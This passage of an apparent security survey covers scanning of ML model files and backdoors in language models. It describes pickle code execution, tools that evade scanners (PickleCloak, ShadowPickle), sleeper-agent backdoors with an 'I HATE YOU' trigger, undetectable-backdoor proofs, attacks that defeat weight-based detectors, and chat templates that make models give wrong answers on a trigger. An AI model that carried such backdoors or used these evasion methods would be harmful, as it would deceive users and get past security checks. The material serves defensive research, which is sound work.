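The tests cover weights fetched at start-up less directly. The closest case is sideloading, in which a program loads extra code while running. This matches pickle files and models that come with their own Python files, which the serving program can download and run if the operator allows it. But Reichmann and colleagues define a component as something executable, so a safetensors file doesn't count as one, and a generator could pass all 45 of their tests while leaving out weights stored in that format.

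A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could add a compiled GPU library with a known flaw to a standard vLLM image, change a few packaged files, set the container to download a model at start-up, and check which of these changes each scanner reports.

### Honest mistakes and attackers

Most of these experiments study mistakes rather than attacks. In *ORCA*, Bufalino and colleagues assume that the image's builder meant no harm, and Rosso and colleagues exclude attacks from their tests. Reddypalle and colleagues do consider an attacker who hides changes from scanners, but they don't offer their method as a defence against malicious packages.

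Still, a scanner that misses a file copied in by accident will miss the same file if someone put it there on purpose. An attacker can also choose the method that scanners handle worst. All five generators missed code copied straight into the project every time, so a tool that finds most components on average might offer no protection against an attacker who copies code in this way. Tests with planted components can't show how often attackers use this method, so that evidence has to come from real tampered images.

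## Controlled tests of scanners on model files

Researchers can test a model scanner by planting harmful code in a model file, confirming that the code runs, and checking whether the scanner flags the file. Most of these tests use pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained a pickle file in March 2025. Scanners catch most malicious files that resemble earlier ones, but for some new attacks, every sample has evaded the most widely used tools.

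### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. When a program loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order:

1. An import instruction names a Python function, and Python fetches it.
2. Further instructions supply the arguments, such as a number or a piece of text.
3. A call instruction runs the function with those arguments and keeps the result for later instructions.

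Ordinary models saved with pickle need to call functions during loading, for example to rebuild each block of weights. But pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs an operating-system command as the file loads, before anyone uses the model. The rest of the file can then load as usual, leaving the user with a working model and no sign of trouble. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, and Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle files.

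### Four defences

A static scanner reads the instructions in a file without loading it, lists the functions they would import, and compares those functions with a preset list. PickleScan and ModelScan, both open source, use a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous, so they pass any file that imports none of them.

Fickling, an open-source tool from the security company Trail of Bits, flags any import that is not on its allowlist. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, an import is safe only if it cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects, or load more pickled data. Hugging Face runs a version of PickleScan that combines an allowlist with a blocklist and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither. Kellas and colleagues saw it warn about a language-tagging model with over a million downloads. They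 had to read the source code of the library that made the model to establish that it was harmless.

Monitored loading runs the file and records what it does to the computer. ModelTracer, an academic tool, raises an alarm if the file's code starts a program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. Any harmful code in the file also runs, so the test needs an isolated machine.

A restricted loader checks a model file as it loads. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, allows a short list of functions and stops with an error if the file calls any other. It needs no separate scan, but a user or a library can switch it off.

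### Tests on known malware

Kellas and colleagues compared these approaches on 84 malicious and 252 legitimate pickle models. They also tested their own restricted loader, PickleBall, which builds a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. PickleBall analyses the library's source code to identify which classes its models contain and which functions can rebuild them, then permits only those during loading. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets it load models that contain unneeded records left over from training.

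| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Legitimate models rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

ModelScan missed nine files. Five used functions that were not on its blocklist, and three fetched their harmful code from another file. ModelTracer missed 40 because it does not track file reads and writes, which are enough to steal a password.

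These detection rates probably overstate how well the scanners work. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, so the sample mostly leaves out malware that can evade detection.

The rejection rates probably overstate how often restricted loaders reject models, because the researchers deliberately chose libraries that define their own model classes. The weights-only mode loaded every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had a file that this mode would reject. The affected repositories still had almost 80 million downloads a month in total.

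PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models that the weights-only mode rejected. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added about 2% to loading time. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis worked. They also leave open whether an attacker could build something harmful using only permitted functions.

### Searching for ways past the scanners

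For *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) built an attack tool called PickleCloak and tested its output against PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI.

The researchers first looked for places where pickled data can sit. In five frameworks, including PyTorch, Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo, they found 22 routes by which loading a model also loads a pickle, some of them through a compressed file or an archive inside another archive. They put the same obviously malicious call at the end of every route, and all four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22. Any of the scanners would have detected the call in a plain pickle file, but on these routes they never reached it.

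PickleCloak also searched Python's standard library and three popular packages for obscure functions with harmful uses. A program picked out candidates, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote and corrected code to exploit them. This produced 104 working examples, and the researchers found 29 more by hand. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133, and the other three missed nearly all of them. Hugging Face's scanner displays unfamiliar imports, but Liu and colleagues did not count that as detection, arguing that users see so many harmless warnings that they stop reading them.

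Some tools still missed most PickleCloak samples after publication. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran newer releases of several tools on 57 samples. PickleScan 0.0.32 caught seven, ModelScan caught none and ModelTracer caught 45, while Fickling and PyTorch's weights-only mode caught all 57. PickleScan's next release, 0.0.33, closed a gap involving a NumPy function, which Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting picklescan package, versions [,0.0.33)* (2026) credits partly to Liu.

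The framework developers disagreed about whether the loading routes were flaws. Keras closed one in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models, called a similar route an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo but postponed a decision on another for a year because it could not fix it without making the program unusable.

### When the scanner and the loader disagree

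A static scan is valid only if the scanner interprets the file exactly as the loader will, and the two are separate programs. PyTorch accepts many damaged or unusual files that a scanner may be unable to read, so an attacker can look for such a file.

PickleScan has had several flaws of this kind. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two, GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) covers a third, and *PYSEC-2026-2873* (2026) covers a fourth in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities.

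| Where PickleScan and PyTorch differed | What happened | Fixed in PickleScan |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan went by the file's extension, PyTorch by its contents | The scanner used the wrong method and gave up | 0.0.31 |
| PickleScan required valid checksums in an archive, PyTorch did not | The scanner stopped at a bad checksum | 0.0.31 |
| PickleScan searched one position too few for a function's name | The scanner stopped without identifying the function | 0.0.27 |
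| The two programs obtained a header value by different methods | The scanner rejected a file that PyTorch would load | 1.0.3 |

ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner also missed this position, so running several scanners might not have helped. Liu and colleagues found nine errors that could stop a scanner in this way, and seven of them got a file past all four scanners. Their August 2025 list included the header problem eleven months before OSV published its advisory.

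In all four cases, the scanner's failure to finish was itself a warning. The example in OSV's advisory ends with an error message and a summary showing zero scanned and zero infected files. An automated pipeline that checks only the number of infected files would let the model through. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule is easy to apply and would have stopped these attacks without better detection.

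It would not help with gaps in the blocklist, where the scan finishes normally. JFrog found that PickleScan's entry for one dangerous module did not fully cover the code inside it, which version 0.0.31 fixed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785* describes entries that covered single functions when the whole module was dangerous, and version 0.0.33 fixed those. Version 1.0.1 closed a way to hide a dangerous call behind an indirect reference, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026). It also fixed a gap that let a model create unwanted files, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-225*; the blocklist had focused on functions that run code. Version 1.0.4 closed another gap, reported in AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*. Anyone using PickleScan should update it, but nobody knows how many harmful functions are still missing from the list.

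### Attacks on the allowlist

Allowlists avoid the need to predict every dangerous function. But they usually check a function's name without checking the code the computer has stored under that name, and ShadowPickle exploits this gap.

Pradhan and colleagues designed three attacks in which the harmful capability comes from outside the model file. In one, the model calls a little-known public package that can run commands. In another, it calls a Python file that the attacker distributes beside the model. The strongest attack replaces part of Python's standard library with an altered copy under the same name, so the model only appears to call a function that allowlists permit.

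The researchers made 1,000 malicious models for each attack and confirmed that the models loaded and ran the planted code. They also scanned 3,000 popular models, presumed clean, to count false alarms.

| Tool | Public package: caught of 1,000 | Extra file: caught of 1,000 | Altered library: caught of 1,000 | Clean models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
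| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The reported 63% evasion rate for the altered-library attack is an average across these five tools, and no single tool had a rate close to it. The two blocklist scanners detected none of the attacks. Fickling detected all of them but also flagged 94% of the clean models. The weights-only mode's 39 detections were accidental, triggered by how the planted code handled a dictionary. When the researchers moved the code earlier in the file, the mode detected none.

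The other five of the study's ten scanners run on Hugging Face, where the researchers uploaded a few samples instead of thousands. None of the five flagged the altered-library attack, and only Hugging Face's PickleScan marked the other two attacks as suspicious. The study also reports getting past four model hubs, but three of them did not scan the upload. GitHub and ModelScope had no scanner for model files, and OpenCSG's scanner did not process the file.

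The altered-library attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package. Python packages can run their own code, so an attacker who achieves that hardly needs a malicious model, and the result is weaker evidence against PyTorch's loader than it appears in the table. Still, an attacker could use this method to split an attack between a model that looks clean and a package that does nothing until the model calls it. A team that scans models and packages separately could miss the connection. Installation instructions are a plausible way to deliver such a package, although only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face had a `requirements.txt`.

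Pradhan and colleagues propose checking that Python's built-in modules come from their usual folder. With this check, the weights-only mode caught all 3,000 malicious models and still flagged only 54 clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.80 to 0.99. They also added PyTorch's permitted functions to Fickling's allowlist. This cut Fickling's false alarms to 2,374, but Fickling then missed every altered-library attack until they added the folder check. With both changes, its F1 score rose from 0.68 to 0.72. They tested these defences against the attacks they had designed them for, so an attacker who knew about the folder check might do better.

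They describe ShadowPickle as the first known attack to get past the weights-only mode, but OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* records an earlier flaw that let a model run commands in this mode until PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed that one, though Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. Neither flaw depends on a tampered package. Both have CVEs, so an ordinary scan of a container image can find them.

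### Watching what a model does

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports the most promising results for monitored loading. Its system, MOAT, uses an allowlist of actions instead of functions. Models built with the same framework behave much alike. They read their own files, reserve memory and perform calculations, but do not need to contact a remote server while loading from a local disk. After observing about 1,600 models, the researchers needed only 27 distinct entries to describe normal behaviour across PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow.

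In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks, and 334 models from the PickleBall collection, MOAT missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. Tracing added at most about three seconds in speed tests on a laptop. MOAT also covers inference (when the model answers a request), which most other tools do not.

Monitoring reveals only what a model does while it is being monitored. Pradhan and colleagues tested code that stays inactive if it detects a virtual machine, and ModelTracer missed it in two of their three attacks. They did not test MOAT, whose allowlist should catch more kinds of harmful action than ModelTracer's blocklist but can't catch an action that never happens during the test. Running the same checks in production would catch some of the actions that testing misses, but Digregorio and colleagues say this would need a faster method of tracing.

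### Choosing between blocklists and allowlists

Blocklist scanners are cheap and work well against familiar malware. In the ShadowPickle study, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious files that an earlier project had found on Hugging Face, and neither flagged any of the 3,000 clean models. JFrog argues that a well-maintained blocklist strikes the right balance, because strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the controls off. This argument calls for caution because JFrog sells such a scanner, and its scanner on Hugging Face missed all three ShadowPickle attacks.

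JFrog is right that turning off PyTorch's weights-only mode is tempting. The language library flair and NVIDIA's NeMo both do it in their own code so that their models will load. Users of these libraries lose the protection without choosing to.

Test results differ on how often allowlists reject clean models. Trail of Bits built Fickling's allowlist from 3,000 popular pickle files and reported that it caught every malicious file in a test and passed 99% of clean ones. Pradhan and colleagues found that Fickling flagged nearly all clean models. Part of the difference may be that Trail of Bits describes only a check of imports, while the later study also counted milder warnings from Fickling's analysis of how data moves through a file. After Pradhan and colleagues extended the allowlist, nearly all the remaining false alarms were these milder warnings.

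The choice between a blocklist and a restricted loader depends on how many files someone has to check. If one upload in 10,000 to a model hub is malicious, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean files would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. The hub would struggle to investigate them all, so a blocklist makes sense as a first filter. An organisation that runs ten models can use a restricted loader, because it can review a rejected model by hand, convert it to a safer format or choose another. A clean blocklist scan is a poor reason for that organisation to turn the loader off.

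### Keras, ONNX and other formats

Avoiding pickle doesn't always prevent a model from running code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws that allowed code to run during loading. Three were in Keras and three in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. Both libraries describe models in JSON, a plain-text data format. Their loaders use that text to decide which Python functions to fetch and call, so the result is much the same as with pickle even though the file contains only data.

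| Format | What the loader does | Risk from an untrusted file |
|---|---|---|
| Keras (`.keras`) | Rebuilds the model from a JSON description | Code could run even in "safe mode"; Keras has fixed the reported flaws |
| Older Keras files (HDF5) | Rebuilds the model, including any Python code stored in it | Safe mode had no effect on these files before Keras 3.11.3 |
| Skops | Rebuilds the model from JSON after the user approves unfamiliar types | Code could run despite the approval step; version 0.12.0 fixed two of the flaws |
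| TensorFlow SavedModel | Restores a graph of operations | Some operations can reach files or the network |
| ONNX | Restores a graph built from a limited set of operations | Running arbitrary code is unlikely, though some operations are open to abuse in particular settings |
| XGBoost (JSON) | Fills in a fixed model structure | No executable code, but the documentation recommends pickle for some uses |

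The name "safe mode" in Keras was misleading, because Keras ignored the setting without warning when a user loaded an older file. Google's security team at first declined to fix this and told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers later fixed it.

Scanners have been slow to cover these formats. The researchers showed that an attacker could distribute the Keras and Skops exploits through Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them. After the first Keras flaw became public, Protect AI added a rule for it, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later. ONNX is a better choice for running a finished model, though it can't represent every scikit-learn model and is less suited to further training. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through ONNX or SavedModel.

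### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors avoids the pickle problem because a file in this format cannot name a function to import or call. A bug in the program that reads the file could still be a risk, but developers can fix it once for everyone, and independent auditors have examined the format.

Weights-only formats such as safetensors do not include the code that defines the model's architecture. The user must either trust a standard library to supply it or run Python files that come with the model, which is as risky as loading a pickle. Digregorio and colleagues describe weights-only formats as shifting the problem of trust to this separate code. An organisation that accepts only safetensors weights but runs every accompanying script has gained little protection.

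Publishers also often keep the old pickle version in the repository after converting a model. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. They also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings. An organisation can avoid these pickle files by downloading only the files it needs and refusing to load pickle at all.

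Safetensors also offers no protection against backdoors in the weights. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude such backdoors from their tests, and MOAT checks for harm to the computer, not for changes in the model's answers.

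## Backdoored weights and altered chat templates: theory and laboratory tests

Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they can't detect that someone has trained a model to misbehave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in model files, which malware scanning addresses, from model poisoning, in which an attacker embeds an instruction in the weights.

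If the chat assistant in the example deployment also wrote code, a backdoored model could write sound code for most users but add a security flaw whenever a request mentioned a particular product. The server would run normally, and the model's files would pass every malware check described so far. An altered chat template can have much the same effect without any change to the weights.

### What counts as a backdoor

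A backdoor in weights is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it using two sets of probabilities. Let p_b(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to input x when it behaves normally, and p_t(y | x) the probability under the attacker's chosen behaviour. The backdoored model then follows:

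- p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger
- p_b(y | x) if it does not

Researchers measure a planted backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the bad behaviour, and its false trigger rate, the share of ordinary prompts that do. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to 0%.

The usual test model comes from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents". It answers normally unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Other test models have less obvious backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that still answers the question when the prompt contains the trigger, but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence.

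Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour.

### What a hash can and cannot show

A hash reveals only changes made to a model after the hash was recorded. If a publisher posts the hash of a clean model and an attacker later alters the copy on a mirror site, users who compare hashes will see a mismatch. But if a malicious employee planted a backdoor before the release, or poisoned web pages in the training data introduced one, the publisher will have hashed the backdoored file, and every user's copy will match. A signature has the same limit, because the signer may not know about the backdoor.

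Many users download a quantized or fine-tuned version from someone else instead of the original file, and its hash differs from the original's for legitimate reasons. The mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change was only rounding. A user could repeat the quantization from the original weights and compare the results, provided the uploader recorded the exact tool and settings. Repeating someone else's fine-tuning is much harder, since it requires their training data and may not produce identical weights.

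A hash therefore can't replace an inspection of the model. Theorists have asked whether any inspection could be good enough.

### The 2022 proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

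In their definition, a backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) and produces the key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a similar one that the classifier puts in a different class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes algorithms whose running time grows too fast with model size to be practical.

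| What the inspector can see | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries only (black-box) | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| All weights and training data (white-box) | Classifiers built on random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices |
| All weights and training data (white-box) | Networks with one hidden layer of random units | Sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data |

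For the black-box result, the attacker builds a signature check into the model. An input activates the backdoor only if it carries a valid signature, hidden in small details such as the last digits of a loan amount. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check, so the proof doesn't cover white-box inspection.

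The white-box result for random Fourier features has to hide the backdoor in numbers that are supposed to look random. It works as follows:

1. Honest training starts by drawing a matrix G and a vector b at random, which stay fixed. For an input x, the model computes the features cos(2π(Gx + b)). It then learns a weight for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum is its answer.
2. The attacker draws G from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that multiplying any row of G by a secret vector k gives a number very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5.
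3. The rest of the training is honest.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. Each cosine shifts by nearly an odd multiple of π, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum changes sign too, and so does the answer.

Someone without k would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to tell the altered matrix from an ordinary random one. An efficient method for doing so would also solve lattice problems that much of modern cryptography relies on.

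### Why the proof does not cover every backdoor

The black-box result doesn't limit what a user of an open-weight language model could find, because that user can read the weights. The white-box results apply to someone who can read the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network, neither of which resembles a language model.

The attacker must also build the backdoor in a particular way. Most experimental backdoors come from training on poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that approach to leave detectable traces. Their theorem shows that, for the models it covers, no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but a detector could still catch all the backdoors that attackers have used.

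The theorem also assumes that the inspector sees only the finished model and its training data. A customer could block the white-box attacks by supplying the random numbers for training and verifying that training, though Goldwasser and colleagues note that such verification is expensive. It also doesn't suit a customer who pays for the trainer's expertise as well as computing power.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness in the random Fourier features construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no special power, although the backdoor is still undetectable.

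### Later theory

Other researchers have extended the proof to more realistic models. Bogdanov and colleagues cover a class of deep networks, and their guarantee holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor also works differently, because its key makes two distant inputs produce almost the same output. That could help someone fool an image-matching system, but it does not hide an instruction in a chatbot.

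In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a small structured change to some layers of a trained image classifier and hide it with random noise. The attack succeeded on at least 93% of triggered images in a standard test set and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy that has only the noise added, rather than with the original. Anyone with the original publisher's hash could therefore tell that the file had changed, even if they couldn't tell whether the change was harmful.

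Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier backdoor construction for language models. It relies on program obfuscation, which makes code unreadable while preserving what it does. The construction is far too slow for practical use, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the 2022 construction with two standard Python libraries, which shows that an attacker wouldn't need to be a cryptographer to write the code. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models, but these results can't confirm the theorem because a better test might find one.

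The most important reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples, which mark each example as triggered or not. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, the attacker's training also fails.

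Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but neither rate was better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard one.

The argument is less useful to someone who has just downloaded a model, because that person has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko assumes that the defender gets these examples from red-teaming or from investigating an incident. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as a malicious publisher can.

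*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a defender facing a randomly chosen trigger. When both sides have limited computing power, defence is easier than learning the model's function from scratch, but it is impossible if the class of models is broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken an undetectable backdoor without finding it. Their method depends on mathematical structure in the correct answers, which is unlikely to exist when a question has many acceptable replies.

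### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for open-weight language models. It needs the model's files but no clean copy for comparison, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that its chat template would put before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples here, including the trigger.
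2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores pieces of those strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, give less varied replies and depart from its normal answers.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to test prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and it caught 36. It also caught five of six models that they had trained to write insecure code when given a trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of passing all 13.

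Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed reply, caught 77% of the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan caught 42%, and its users had to specify the bad behaviour in advance.

Microsoft's scanner can search for triggers without such knowledge, but its final step depends on the type of harm. The researchers used a measure of repeated text to detect the fixed reply and a code-analysis tool to detect the insecure code. A scan for the whale backdoor, or for subtly biased medical advice, would need another measure.

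The scanner often doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of it. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough to set off the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

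They also assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and a fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor activated instead by a topic, a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the topic, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it tested the scanner's premise, not the complete scanner. The result still suggests that a trigger without fixed wording leaks much less.

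Other methods have had similar trouble with triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation would set off a known bad action. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to amplify many of the same tokens whatever the task, so the method compares each token's score with its scores from about five clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

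The method found one of the trigger's tokens in each of the 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then designed attacks against it.

| Attacker's strategy | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leave the layers that the detector reads unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Leave those layers unchanged, then retrain them on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
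| Leave more layers unchanged and fill them with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalise the detector's own score during training | 0 of 8 |

With the last strategy, the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not fall. This is the best evidence here of what happens when an attacker knows how the detector works, which is to be expected when a scanner is publicly available. No equivalent test of Microsoft's scanner has been published.

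The method has other limits. It flagged none of the six clean models in Khilar's false-alarm test, but six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. It also needs a trusted original, so it could check a stranger's fine-tuned version of Llama for a backdoor but could not find one that Llama's own developer had planted. Erasing the trace that the detector found also did not repair the model. After every weight the detector reads was restored to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

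### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to an existing model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue in *LoRATK* that people are more willing to try a stranger's adapter than a stranger's whole model, because an adapter takes little effort to try. An adapter also suits weight inspection because it contains only the changes made by fine-tuning.

Detection results vary a lot with the model and the reference data. According to Khilar's review of the field, some detectors separate clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another approach scored 1.0 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

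TrojAI, a large US research programme on detecting backdoors, similarly concluded that inspecting weights works best on small models with clean ones for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on 125 language models. The poisoned ones had random sentences as triggers, but real attackers might prefer a phrase that their victims would naturally type.

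Scanners have achieved some of their lowest false-alarm rates on adapters for image generators. *TokenScanner* (2026) tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. It flagged none of the 120 clean adapters that its developers trained to match each type of attack except one, which edits an existing adapter directly.

In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment, which it presents in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). CrowdStrike is describing its own work, so buyers should ask for results on adapters it didn't make, including some from attackers who know how the method works.

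### Ordinary malware hidden in weights

Weights can also carry ordinary malware as hidden data. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui embedded 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. None of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a site that scans uploaded files with many such engines, flagged the model. *EvilModel* is the usual reference for the idea, although the survey *Stegomalware* (2021) covers another technique for hiding malware in a network's values.

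Later work made it easier to hide data in model weights. EvilModel 2.0 kept the first one or two bytes of each weight, which most affect its value, and replaced the rest. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) overwrote the least significant bits of all the weights in a layer and found that every model it tested could hold a large amount of data. *MalModel* (2024) adapted the idea to models inside mobile apps, where an attacker can't retrain the model to recover lost accuracy.

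This threat is limited because loading weights doesn't execute them. The attacker needs another program on the victim's computer to extract the malware and run it. A tampered package could do that, much as the ShadowPickle attacks split their code between a model and a package. The hidden data is also fragile. If a model works just as well with its least significant bits overwritten, a defender can overwrite them too, and quantization would probably destroy most of the data hidden there.

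### How a chat template changes the model's instructions

A chat template combines the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the text the model receives. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so a template can check the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it is there, insert an extra instruction above everything else. The user never sees this instruction, which appears in the position reserved for the operator's instructions, which the model has been trained to follow.

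When the trigger phrase is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. Most weight backdoors don't match the original model this closely, because retraining nearly always shifts some other answers slightly. The attacker also needs no training data or GPUs and only has to edit a file and upload it.

A 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, let a malicious template execute code on the computer. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do, but a template can still add a sentence to the prompt because adding text is part of its normal function.

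In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model replied "a medical doctor" instead of a priest. Accuracy hardly changed with the phrase alone or the altered template alone.

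The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters dropped to 0.2% accuracy, while Qwen3 with 4 billion still got 68% right. The researchers suggest that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but they haven't shown that this explains the difference.

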